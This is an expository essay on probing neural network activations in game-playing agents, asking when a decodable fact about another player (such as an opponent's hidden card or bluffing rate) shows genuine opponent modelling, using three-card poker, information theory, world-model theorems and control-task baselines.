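# Decodability versus causal use: when a probe shows that an agent models other agents

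## What probes measure and what counts as modelling another agent

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network contains while it processes an input. A researcher records the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from them. The fact's decodability is how well the probe predicts it on new data. Probing first became common in language research, where probes predicted properties such as part of speech. Researchers have since applied it to agents that play games with or against others, using probes to predict facts about another player, such as which cards an opponent holds, where a partner is heading, or how quickly a partner works. When a probe predicts such facts well, researchers have often concluded that the agent models the other player.

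That conclusion matters because it serves as evidence that training for reward can produce theory of mind, the ability to infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of others. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an artificial agent may instead learn simpler decision rules or spurious correlations that solve the same task. Such shortcuts may fail when the task changes. For example, *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) reports that small alterations to theory-of-mind tasks drastically lowered language models' accuracy.

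### The agent and its activations

An agent receives an observation, a list of numbers describing what it can detect of its surroundings, and returns an action. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and in modern work a neural network usually computes it. The game also gives a reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. Training adjusts the network's weights over many thousands of games to increase the total reward.

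Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, studied three agents that move around a flat space with three landmarks. The reward is higher when each landmark has an agent close to it and when there are fewer collisions. At every time step, an agent receives 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the positions of the landmarks and the other two agents relative to itself. These numbers pass through two layers of 128 units, whose 256 values are the activations, and then five output values determine how the agent accelerates.

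These agents have no memory, so their activations at any moment depend only on the current 14 numbers. A recurrent network also receives some of its own activations from the previous step. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup in a shared kitchen. The agent's hidden state at time t is h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t), where h_{t−1} is the previous hidden state and o_t is the new observation. The policy picks an action from h_t alone. The partner in each episode has traits, such as how fast it prepares ingredients and how fast it serves. The agent never observes these traits directly, and the training objective has no term for predicting them. The hidden state can still accumulate evidence about them over hundreds of steps, and Mon-Williams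 and colleagues conclude that it does.

### Fitting a probe

To fit a probe, a researcher freezes the trained weights, lets the agent play, and stores the activations together with the true answer, which the simulator can supply even when the agent has no access to it. The activations become the probe's input and the true answer its target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives the linear version as

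ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the vector of activations, W and b are the numbers to fit, and g turns the raw output into a prediction, for instance into probabilities that sum to one. For a yes-or-no fact there is a geometric picture, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. The probe amounts to a flat dividing plane in the space of activations, with the weight vector at right angles to it. Activations on one side count as yes and those on the other side as no.

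Fitting the probe does not change the network. Alain and Bengio, who named these classifiers "probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), emphasized this and added that their probes measure only how linearly separable the classes are at a given layer. They also noted that the fitting problem is convex, so fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

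The probe is kept linear because a sufficiently flexible one can recover any property that is computable from the network's input, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out in summarising the debate. A flexible probe's success would therefore reveal little about the network. Matiisen and colleagues applied the same kind of linear probe to the landmark agents' observations and to their first hidden layer, and the hidden layer gave more accurate predictions of which landmark another agent would end up covering. Everything in that layer comes from the 14 observed numbers, so the network had rearranged the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

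### What a test accuracy means

Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on examples that were not used to fit the probe. How strict a test this is depends on how the researcher divides the data. In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained a network to play the card game Indian Rummy and divided the data by whole games. Moments from the same game resemble each other, so splitting a game between the training and test sets would leak answers from one to the other. Mon-Williams and colleagues had 20 episodes for each combination of partner speeds and put 16 in the training set and 4 in the test set. Their accuracy therefore describes new episodes with speed combinations that were also in the training set, which is an easier test than new combinations.

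A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One simple baseline is a rule that always gives the most frequent answer. Under the standard training method, one of the landmark agents covered the third landmark in 99% of the group's successful episodes, so a readout could predict its destination almost perfectly without using any activations. Before measuring decodability, Matiisen and colleagues noticed this imbalance and removed it by shuffling the order of the agents in every episode. The readout from the first hidden layer then scored between 50% and 70%, with chance at 33%.

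*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) puts the comparison into a formula, the recovery:

recovery = (acc − maj) / (1 − maj).

Here acc is the probe's test accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always naming the most frequent answer. A score of zero means the probe does no better than that constant answer, and a score of one means every test answer is correct. Researchers also use control tasks, which have randomly assigned labels, to find out how much a probe can learn by itself.

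A low score is hard to interpret, because a fact that is not linearly decodable at the chosen layer may still be present in the network in some other form or place. A high score is informative about the activations but does not show whether the network uses what the probe finds, a gap that Belinkov notes early work took for granted. The probe is trained separately from the network, on recorded activations, so the network's own task plays no part in the experiment. *When Does Reward Teach State?* therefore uses "recovers the state" to mean linearly recoverable "and nothing more", and addresses the effect on the agent's actions in a separate experiment.

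### Opponent models and reactive policies

In the older literature on game-playing programs, a designer builds in the model of the other agent. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal or its class of behaviour. Much of the early work concerned chess and similar contests, which is why the term "opponent modelling" is still used even when the other agent is a partner. In fictitious play, one of the oldest examples, from 1951, each player counts the other's past moves and treats their frequencies as the other's strategy.

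Nobody has built an opponent-modelling function into a trained network, so we have to define an opponent model by what to look for inside the network. An opponent model is an internal variable that tracks a hidden property of another agent (opponent or partner), that the agent infers from the other's behaviour, and that guides the agent's own choices. This definition excludes a variable that tracks a face-up card, because the card is not hidden. It also excludes a guess about an opponent's hand that rests only on which cards remain in the deck, because the agent does not infer it from the opponent's behaviour. Finally, it excludes any variable that no decision depends on, even an accurate one.

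A reactive policy, such as "repeat the last move if it won, otherwise switch", maps recent observations or rewards to actions without estimating any hidden property of the other agent. Reactive policies can perform very well. Training against a population of opponents fits the policy to their habits, so the agent may seem to understand each opponent, although the only thing inside it that changes between opponents is its response to what it has just observed.

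What counts as modelling another agent is open to dispute. Albrecht and Stone include in implicit modelling some programs that have a set of ready-made strategies and learn to follow whichever does best. Each strategy may work best against one kind of opponent, so the program's choice encodes something about the opponent without any explicit prediction. Under the narrower definition, such a program is reactive if it records only its own winnings. That definition suits the study of probes better because it specifies a variable that a researcher can look for and alter.

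### A three-card example

A three-card poker game makes the difficulty precise. Kuhn designed it in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* to be simple enough to solve completely. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king (J, Q and K). Each of two players gets one card, and the third card stays unseen. The agent moves first, holds Q, and checks, meaning it passes without betting. Kuhn shows that a first player with Q may as well check. The opponent is equally likely to hold J or K. It always bets with K and bluffs with J one time in three, as the second player does after a check in Kuhn's solution.

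In six typical hands the following happens.

| Opponent's card | Opponent's action | Hands out of six | Best guess from the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | bet | 3 | K (right) |
| J | bet | 1 | K (wrong) |
| J | check | 2 | J (right) |

Four of the six hands contain a bet, and in three of those four the opponent has K. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

P(K | bet) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 0.75.

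A check always means the opponent holds J. A decoder given only whether the opponent bet or checked can answer K after a bet and J after a check, and it will be right in five hands out of six, or 83.3%. No decoder with the same information can do better, because this one already picks the likelier card in each case.

Suppose a researcher trains an agent on this game and finds a probe that correctly predicts the opponent's hidden card in 83% of test hands. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so the recovery is about 0.67. The agent never sees the card, but its observation contains one bit, bet or check, and any network that carries this bit into its activations will produce the same score. The probe cannot distinguish an agent that has computed a 75% chance of K from one that only encodes the bet, because the two quantities always change together. A score reliably above 83.3% would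 not be evidence of modelling either, since it would suggest that the hidden card had leaked into the agent's input.

### Four claims behind one score

A good probe score may appear to support any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

- The activations copy something visible.
- The activations combine past observations into an estimate of something hidden.
- The policy uses that estimate.
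- The policy uses it as an estimate about the other agent.

The 83.3% establishes only copying. Evidence of an estimate requires a fact that the current observation does not reveal. Suppose the opponents differ, and each bets when holding J with its own probability b. The chance of K after a bet is then 1/(1 + b), which falls from 1 against an opponent who never bluffs to 1/2 against one who always does. A bet looks the same whatever b is, so if a probe can read b from the activations at the moment of the bet, the agent must have carried something over from earlier hands.

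Mohan trained a linear probe to predict the opponent's thirteen cards in rummy and compared it with card counting, which spreads probability evenly over the cards whose whereabouts are unknown. The opponent held 47.2% of the thirteen cards that the probe ranked most likely, compared with 37.3% for card counting. Mohan reports this under the heading "Emergent Opponent Modelling". The activations do contain more information than the card count. However, the network's input already lists the cards the opponent has discarded and those it has picked up from the open pile, and the comparison does not rule out that a predictor trained directly on those lists would do as well. The experiment also does not test whether the agent would discard differently if the decoded hand were different. Not every game-playing network contains estimates of hidden cards in readable form. In *SkyNet* (2026), linear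 probes on the baseline version of a card-playing agent explained none of the variation in the total of the opponent's hidden cards, and the best representation in a version with additional training tasks explained about 17%.

A probe can decode an estimate that the agent does not use. An agent's activations might carry an excellent estimate of b even though it calls bets at the same rate against everybody. The probe would succeed, but the estimate would make no difference to play. Philosophers face the same problem when they ask whether a network represents anything. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal, which requires that the system use the information in its activations to perform its task. Harding also requires that the system be capable of misrepresentation, so that a wrong internal state can explain a failure. The 2025 paper drops this second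 condition on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. For game-playing agents, mistakes are useful evidence whether or not that condition is needed, because an agent that relies on an estimate should make mistakes when the estimate is wrong, such as folding the winning queen to a bluff. The direct test is to change the activations while the network runs, by steering or patching, and observe whether the action changes. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) call what their probes decode from language models "internal beliefs" and ask separately how well the models act on them.

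Even an estimate that guides play may not be about the other agent. When the agent holds Q, "the opponent has K" and "I will lose if we show our cards" are true in the same hands. An agent with a variable for its own prospects would pass every test so far, and a probe for the opponent's card would reach full accuracy by reading that variable. Varying the agent's own card distinguishes the two. When the agent holds K, it cannot lose a showdown, but the opponent may hold either J or Q, so only a variable for the opponent's card would still vary.

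The landmark agents raise the same difficulty. If all three agents end up at different landmarks, a probe that detects only the agent's own destination can rule out one of the three landmarks for each of the others and guess correctly half the time. Matiisen and colleagues measured accuracies of 50% to 70%, the low end of which matches this guess rate, so 33% chance is too low a baseline for a claim about other agents' intentions.

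## What theory says an agent must represent about others

Information theory sets an upper limit on how much any network's activations can contain about another player. An agent must represent at least what it needs to perform well, which depends on the task. Predicting a player's next action can require much more information about that player than choosing well against them.

### Activations hold no more than the agent has observed

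Let Z be a hidden fact about the other player, H everything the agent has observed and done so far, and A its activations. The network computes A from H and has no other access to Z. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(Z; A) ≤ I(Z; H),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing can lose information about Z but cannot add any. In the three-card game, an agent holding Q starts with one bit of uncertainty about the opponent's card, since J and K are equally likely. The opponent's bet or check removes 0.46 bits on average, so no network can carry more than 0.46 bits about the card, however large it is. Training does not get around this limit. It can teach a network what a bet usually means, but the trained weights are the same in every hand and so cannot tell one hidden card from another.

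H is the whole history, not just the latest observation, so the limit is looser for a recurrent agent than for one without memory.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used the data processing inequality to argue that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. They concluded that, in a certain sense, probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all", and that the field needs a definition of how easy information is to extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) argues that the inequality fails for the information a learner with limited data can extract, and that processing noisy data can make it more useful.

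Suppose one kind of opponent always repeats its previous action and another always switches. Two successive actions reveal the kind with certainty, so they carry one bit about it. Any linear probe that receives the two actions as separate numbers gets at least one of the four combinations wrong. If the network computes whether the two actions match, a linear probe on that value is always right. The network has added no information about the opponent, but it has made the bit in the history accessible to a linear probe. A probe's score therefore measures the accessibility of information, which *Conditional probing* (2021) formalises as usable information.

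### Belief states and prediction

The most useful summary of a history is the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden facts given everything observed so far. For a fixed hidden fact z, such as the opponent's style of play, Bayes' rule updates the belief b after each new event o:

b′(z) ∝ P(o | z) · b(z).

A belief state over everything hidden that affects the future is a sufficient statistic, which means that someone who has it and can see the current state can't predict what comes next any better by also knowing the rest of the history. Sobotka and colleagues use a similar definition from game theory, in which a belief is a distribution over hidden variables that is sufficient for optimal decisions. However, a sufficient statistic may contain more information than a network needs.

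Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, argue that a network trained to predict poker records does need it. They write the probability of the next event x as a sum over hidden states z, such as the cards:

p(x | h) = Σ_z p(x | z, h) · p(z | h).

The equation supports the conclusion that a network trained to predict all the next events must keep whatever about the other player changes its predictions, and can discard the rest. This is weaker than their inference that the network must carry information at least as strong as the belief p(z | h). If two beliefs give the same probabilities for everything that can still happen, the network can treat them as one. For example, when a player folds, never shows the cards and leaves the table, a predictor can forget what the cards probably were.

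Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, work out the belief state for two agents that react to each other. They model each agent as a small machine that has hidden internal states, emits actions and changes state in response to the other's actions. If an observer's beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent after every update, so the observer can track each agent separately. With three internal states per agent and two possible actions, tracking them separately takes 7 numbers instead of the 17 needed for a joint belief. The beliefs don't start out independent in card games with a single deck, because anyone who learns that one player has the king knows that the other does not.

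Ehrlich and colleagues find such separate beliefs in trained transformers. But they also prove that any joint process made of two series of events can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. A network may therefore keep a separate belief for each part because this is an efficient way to predict, whether or not it distinguishes agents from other parts of a process.

### What reward requires

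A network trained on reward need keep only what changes its best action. In the three-card game, let each player pay an ante of 1 chip and let a bet cost 1 chip. The agent holds Q, has checked, and faces a bet. Calling instead of folding leaves it 3 chips better off if the opponent has J and 1 chip worse off if the opponent has K. Relative to folding, calling is worth

3·P(J) − P(K).

The opponent described earlier bluffs with J one time in three, so after a bet P(J) is 1/4 and P(K) is 3/4, and the agent gets the same average result whether it calls, folds or tosses a coin to decide. A probe still predicts the opponent's card correctly in 83.3% of hands, but the agent cannot earn anything from that guess. Seeing the actual card would be worth an average of 3/4 of a chip whenever the opponent bets, because the agent could call only against J. By the data-processing inequality, no amount of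 computation on what the agent has observed can add information about the card.

Calling with Q against an opponent that bluffs at rate b is worth (3b − 1)/(1 + b), which is zero only when b = 1/3, the rate in Kuhn's solution. An agent that meets only opponents that bluff at this rate gets no reward for estimating the opponent's card when it holds Q.

Suppose instead that half the opponents are tight and never bluff, while the other half are loose and always bet. When the agent holds Q, a loose opponent bets twice as often as a tight one, so a bet raises the probability that the opponent is loose from 1/2 to 2/3. Only loose opponents bet with J, and they hold it half the time, so P(J) after a bet is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Calling therefore gains 3 × 1/3 − 2/3 = 1/3 of a chip on average.

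An agent that knows its opponent's type can call loose opponents, for an average gain of 1 chip, and fold to tight ones, for a gain of 0. Since two thirds of the bets come from loose opponents, its expected gain when facing a bet is 2/3 of a chip, twice what it would be without knowing the type. An agent can therefore now earn more reward by remembering how its opponent has played.

The agent does not need to remember much. Suppose it plays many hands against the same opponent, holds Q every time, and sees the opponent's card whenever neither player folds. Loose and tight opponents both bet with K, so seeing a K doesn't help the agent tell them apart. The first J the agent sees reveals the opponent's type, because a loose opponent bets with J and a tight one checks.

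| What the history shows | Chance that the next action is a bet | Value of calling a bet | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No J yet | 3/4 | +1/3 | call |
| The opponent bet with J (loose) | 1 | +1 | call |
| The opponent checked with J (tight) | 1/2 | −1 | fold |

A network trained to predict the opponent's next action must distinguish all three rows, since each gives a different probability. An agent trained on reward can treat the first two rows as the same and still play perfectly. A probe on its activations might then separate tight opponents from everyone else but not loose opponents from unknown ones. An agent can therefore play optimally even when a probe fails to decode the full belief state.

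The example also shows that an opponent model can be hard to distinguish from a reactive policy. The agent needs one bit, which records whether this opponent has ever checked. That bit meets the definition of an opponent model, but using it amounts to following the rule "call until the opponent checks, then fold".

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a general result of this kind. Their agent faces one of several conditions, here the two types of opponent, without being told which. If two conditions lead to the same visible situation but require different actions there, an agent that performs near-optimally in both must have different memory contents in each. Its memory can be the same if one action is good enough in both.

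They also bound how different the memories must be. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, the distance between the two distributions of memory contents is at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, where each η is

η = shortfall from the optimum / (chance of reaching the situation × cost of a wrong action).

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the poker example, a wrong call or fold costs 1 chip on average, and a tight opponent bets half the time. If the agent is within 0.05 chips of the optimum against each type, each η is at most 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8.

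This condition is strict because the optimum is that of a player who knows the opponent's type from the start. An agent that must learn the type by calling loses a chip for every K that a tight opponent shows before its first J, or one chip on average. The theorem tolerates a shortfall of less than a quarter of a chip, so it applies if the agent can first watch the opponent play other people, but not if it must learn the type by calling. Yamin and colleagues also note that the theorem does not specify how memory separates the conditions. A stored instruction to fold would satisfy it as well as a stored estimate of the opponent's type.

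### Whether world-model theorems reach other agents

A more ambitious argument is that any sufficiently capable agent must model its environment. Other agents are part of that environment, so such an agent might have to model them too.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent continues to choose well when someone changes its environment, its choices across all such changes determine an approximate causal model. The model specifies which variables influence which and how strongly, and it is exact if the choices are optimal. The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent switches from one action to another.

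In the card game, an optimal agent holding Q is told that its opponent is tight, but that with probability m a device replaces the opponent's action with a bet. The agent should fold when m is small and call when m is large, switching where 3·m·P(J) = P(K), with both probabilities taken before the opponent acts. If it switches at m = 1/3, it is acting as if J and K were equally likely. An investigator who knows the payoffs can learn something about the deal from the agent's choices alone.

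In this framework, an opponent's card and betting habits are variables that affect the payoff, so the theorem applies to other agents. But it requires the agent to choose well under changes to every variable in the environment and under all mixtures of those changes. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine its payoff, which holds for a final call but not for a bet that the opponent will answer. Richens and Everitt expect that a proof is possible without this second assumption. The result covers "almost all" environments, excluding finely tuned cases in which a variable has no effect on expected payoff. Training against a few kinds of opponent covers far less than the required range of changes. An agent trained only against tight and loose opponents can play perfectly against both without encoding what to do against one that bluffs half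 the time.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace the many changes with many goals. Their agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n sub-goals in sequence, or of several such sequences as alternatives, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. To estimate how often an action leads to a given state, they offer the agent a choice between two goals. One is for that outcome to occur at most k times in a series of attempts, and the other is for it to occur more often. The value of k at which the agent's choice switches reveals the probability P, with an error of at most

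√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 1/2 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51 and 0.01 when n = 5,001. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

This theorem does not cover most game-playing agents, because they pursue one goal, such as winning, rather than thousands. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy gives no information about the transition probabilities if the agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state, which is false in games with hidden cards, and that the transition probabilities never change, which is false when an opponent learns.

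*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that sometimes act at random. The extension requires the agent to be good at goals about the true hidden state, such as the hidden cards in poker, including goals it could achieve without ever finding out that it had. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only what the agent can observe, an optimal agent need not represent the underlying world. A poker agent is rewarded for the chips it wins, so it has no reason to represent cards that never affect its winnings.

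Even where the theorems apply, they guarantee only a model of what happens next, which need not include a model of another mind. A table of how often an opponent bets in each situation would be enough, without any variable for the opponent's goals or beliefs. Richens and colleagues suggest that simple navigation tasks with a single agent could give rise to world models that support social cognition, without social pressures. They also stress that their proof shows that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else.

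### Harding's criteria for representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property: the activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strict necessary and sufficient conditions, and turns each into a test.

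Activations count as carrying information about a property if a probe can read the property from them. To test whether the network uses that information, the researcher makes the property harder to read from the activations, while leaving other properties as readable as before, and checks whether performance gets worse in the expected way. This test needs several different probes, because the network may read the information differently from any single probe. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher finds a case where the network fails and moves the activations towards the true value of the property. If performance then improves in the expected way, the original activations misrepresented the property.

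The opponent that bluffs one time in three passes only the information test. Suppose the agent estimates the opponent's card and uses that estimate to compare the values of calling and folding. If a researcher erased what the bet revealed, the estimate would return to 50% for each card, and calling would appear to be worth a full chip. An agent that used to fold would now call, which shows that the estimate had a causal role. But its average winnings would stay the same, because calling and folding are both worth 0 against this opponent. Harding's test requires worse performance, so it would miss this causal role. When an agent's actions have equal value, a researcher should therefore measure the actions as well as the score.

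The use test can succeed when opponents are either tight or loose. When the agent faces a bet, it can gain 2/3 of a chip if it knows the opponent's type, but at most 1/3 if it doesn't. The loss should come from calling tight opponents or folding to loose ones. When the agent holds K, it should call a bet from either type, so erasing the type should do no harm. If it does, Harding would suspect that the intervention has also damaged other information.

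Richens and colleagues argue that using interventions to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning, because expecting the agent to adapt sensibly after an edit already assumes that it has a causal model. This objection is weaker when the question is only whether one variable guides a choice, because the agent's action may stay the same after the edit.

Misrepresentation matters because measuring how much information an internal state carries cannot show whether the state is wrong. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses, who reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. Their internal state carries as much information about the object as it would without the glasses. Similarly, if a poker agent stored "loose" for every tight opponent and "tight" for every loose one, a probe would still identify the type perfectly, because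 the probe learns whichever code the agent uses. But the agent would call tight opponents and fold to loose ones. Replacing the stored value with the correct one should improve its play.

This test concerns the agent's own mistakes, whereas false-belief tests examine whether it can represent someone else's. The researcher also has to decide what the variable is supposed to represent. Suppose a tight opponent once bets with J by accident, and the agent calls all of that opponent's later bets. The variable is wrong if it represents the opponent's type, but correct if it records that the opponent has bluffed, even though it leads to bad decisions. When two properties usually occur together, Harding suggests testing on cases where one occurs without the other. Here the researcher could let the same opponent check with J in many later hands. An agent that estimates the type should go back to folding,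 while one that only records whether the opponent has ever bluffed should keep calling.

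## Control tasks and baselines for probes

Harding's information test requires only that a probe can read a property from the activations. But a probe has its own weights, and it may succeed by memorising answers or by reading something the agent can plainly see. Researchers therefore compare the probe's score with those of other predictors, and each comparison rules out a different explanation for a high score.

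### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether probes for grammar read it from a language model or learn it themselves. They used ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. A control task for such a probe takes three steps:

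1. For each distinct word, draw a tag at random and keep it fixed, so that the word has the same tag in every sentence.
2. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags.
3. Subtract its test accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real tags.

The result is the selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

No rule of grammar predicts the random tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Each word's tag stays fixed, so this also works on test sentences whose words occurred in training.

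A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points of accuracy are therefore poor evidence that the activations contain more grammatical information than the linear probe found. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy.

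To adapt the method to an opponent's hidden card, we need something that recurs in the game as words do in text. The natural choice is the situation the agent can see, meaning its own card and the betting so far. The researcher labels each distinct situation with a random card, keeps that label whenever the situation recurs, and trains the same probe on these labels.

The three-card game is too small for a control task to be informative. When the agent holds Q, there are only two situations, a bet and a check, and any probe can learn an arbitrary answer for each. Control accuracy is 100%, accuracy on the real card is 83.3%, and selectivity is −16.7 points. The real task is harder because a bet can come with either card, while the control task has one right answer per situation. Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks partly because the tasks remove this kind of ambiguity. In rummy,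 by contrast, almost no situation occurs twice, so memorising can't help on test hands, and every probe scores at chance on the control task. The researcher can avoid this by defining situations more coarsely, for example by the last few actions.

Another control shuffles the real labels within each situation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this with probes that predict which hidden states from a language model's reasoning will succeed in a patching test. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position preserves that pattern but removes any other relationship between the states and their labels. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

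In the card game, the researcher would shuffle the opponent's cards among hands with the same betting and the same card for the agent. The opponent would still hold K in three quarters of the hands where it bet, so a probe would also score 83.3% on the shuffled cards. Its selectivity would be zero, correctly showing that the whole score came from the visible action.

Shuffling labels across the entire data set is a much weaker control. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) found that probes for the beliefs of story characters fell to chance on permuted labels, and took this to confirm that the probes were selective. However, permuted labels have no relation to the inputs, so even a probe that memorises every training label should score at chance on the test set.

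High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe memorised its labels, but it does not show that the decoded fact was hidden from the agent. In rummy, the opponent's latest discard lies face up and is part of the network's input. A linear probe could read it almost perfectly while failing on arbitrary labels, so selectivity would be high. Selectivity would also be high if the agent encoded an accurate estimate of the opponent's bluffing rate but never used it.

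Low selectivity is ambiguous too, because control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but another test in the same paper indicated the opposite.

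### Comparisons with other predictors

For facts visible to the agent, the observation baseline is a probe of the same kind trained on the agent's observations. If it does as well as the probe on the activations, the network may only have passed on what it received. In the three-card game, both probes score 83.3%. Such baselines can be surprisingly strong. When Pimentel and colleagues compared the language model BERT with a fixed list of numbers for each word, which ignores the rest of the sentence, BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages.

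A linear probe on raw observations is a weak baseline when the answer depends on a combination of them. Sobotka and colleagues found that such a probe predicted an opponent's action frequencies almost as well as their probes of language models did, but stayed near chance for the opponent's type. A probe on activations that beats this baseline shows that the network has put the information into a more accessible form. To test whether the activations hold anything from earlier in the game, the researcher needs a stronger predictor, such as a separate neural network, trained on the current observation alone. If the probe beats that too, the agent has probably remembered something.

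The same strong predictor, trained on the whole observation history, estimates how much anyone could infer from that history. This estimate helps prevent a researcher from crediting the agent with special insight just because a probe beats a simple rule, such as card counting in rummy. The data-processing inequality implies that no probe can beat a perfect predictor. If a probe beats the trained one, either the predictor needs more training or hidden information has leaked into the activations.

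In a small game with a known opponent, Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior, the probability of each hidden card given the public information and the agent's own card. The researcher can use it to calculate the highest possible accuracy, which is 83.3% in the three-card game, and so avoid mistaking unavoidable errors for ignorance. The researcher can also compare the probe's probabilities with the posterior for each hand, but a probe that reads only the bet or check will match the posterior too. A better test is to change the opponent's bluffing rate without refitting the probe, and see whether the probe's output moves towards the new posterior as the agent gains experience.

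Researchers can also mistakenly credit training with something an untrained network would do. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes earlier observations into its hidden state, and a probe may be able to recover them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word layer with random ones. Probes identified parts of speech with 91.3% accuracy from the word layer, 95.7% from the first random layer and 97.8% from the same layer of the trained model. Random weights therefore produced about two thirds of the trained layer's improvement over the word layer.

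A model can also learn to encode facts that its task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. They then probed for tense on sentences in mixed tenses. In their simplest model, the probe scored 82.2%, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from word vectors pretrained on other text. With randomly initialized word vectors, the probe scored about 60% on a similar model. For a game-playing agent, the corresponding comparison is with a copy trained in a setting where the probed fact is not useful.

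One baseline predicts the probe's target from only the agent's own goal and past actions. If it matches the probe's accuracy, the probe may not be reading a representation of the other player. This baseline matters for the landmark agents because one agent's destination narrows down the others'. In poker, an agent that folds to tight opponents and calls loose ones reveals the opponent's type through its own folds, so a probe might be reading a memory of those folds. The baseline can be too strict, since the agent may have folded because it had estimated the opponent's type. Probing after the opponent has revealed its type but before the agent has responded helps separate these cases.

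The test set should hold out whole episodes, and preferably whole opponents. Suppose ten opponents differ in how often they bluff, and each has a favourite bet size. A probe could identify an opponent by its bet size and output the bluffing rate it learned for that opponent. It would succeed in new episodes with the same ten opponents but fail with an eleventh. A control task that gives each opponent a random label can detect this problem. If a probe predicts those labels in new episodes, the activations identify individual opponents, and only a test on new opponents can show that the activations encode bluffing in general.

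### Usable information

Accuracy counts right answers and ignores how confident a predictor was. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure in bits that depends on which predictors are allowed. Let V be a set of predictors, such as all linear probes, Z the hidden fact and A the activations. The uncertainty that remains after the best predictor in V has seen A is

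U(Z | A) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[A](Z)],

where f[A](Z) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true answer, E is the average over cases, and inf is the lowest value that the predictors can approach. If U(Z) is the uncertainty without any input, the usable information is

I_V(A → Z) = U(Z) − U(Z | A).

When V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages, which in principle contain as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text, although a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decryption increases the usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for this measure.

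*Conditional probing* measures what the activations add to a baseline B, such as the current observation:

I_V(A → Z | B) = U(Z | B) − U(Z | B, A).

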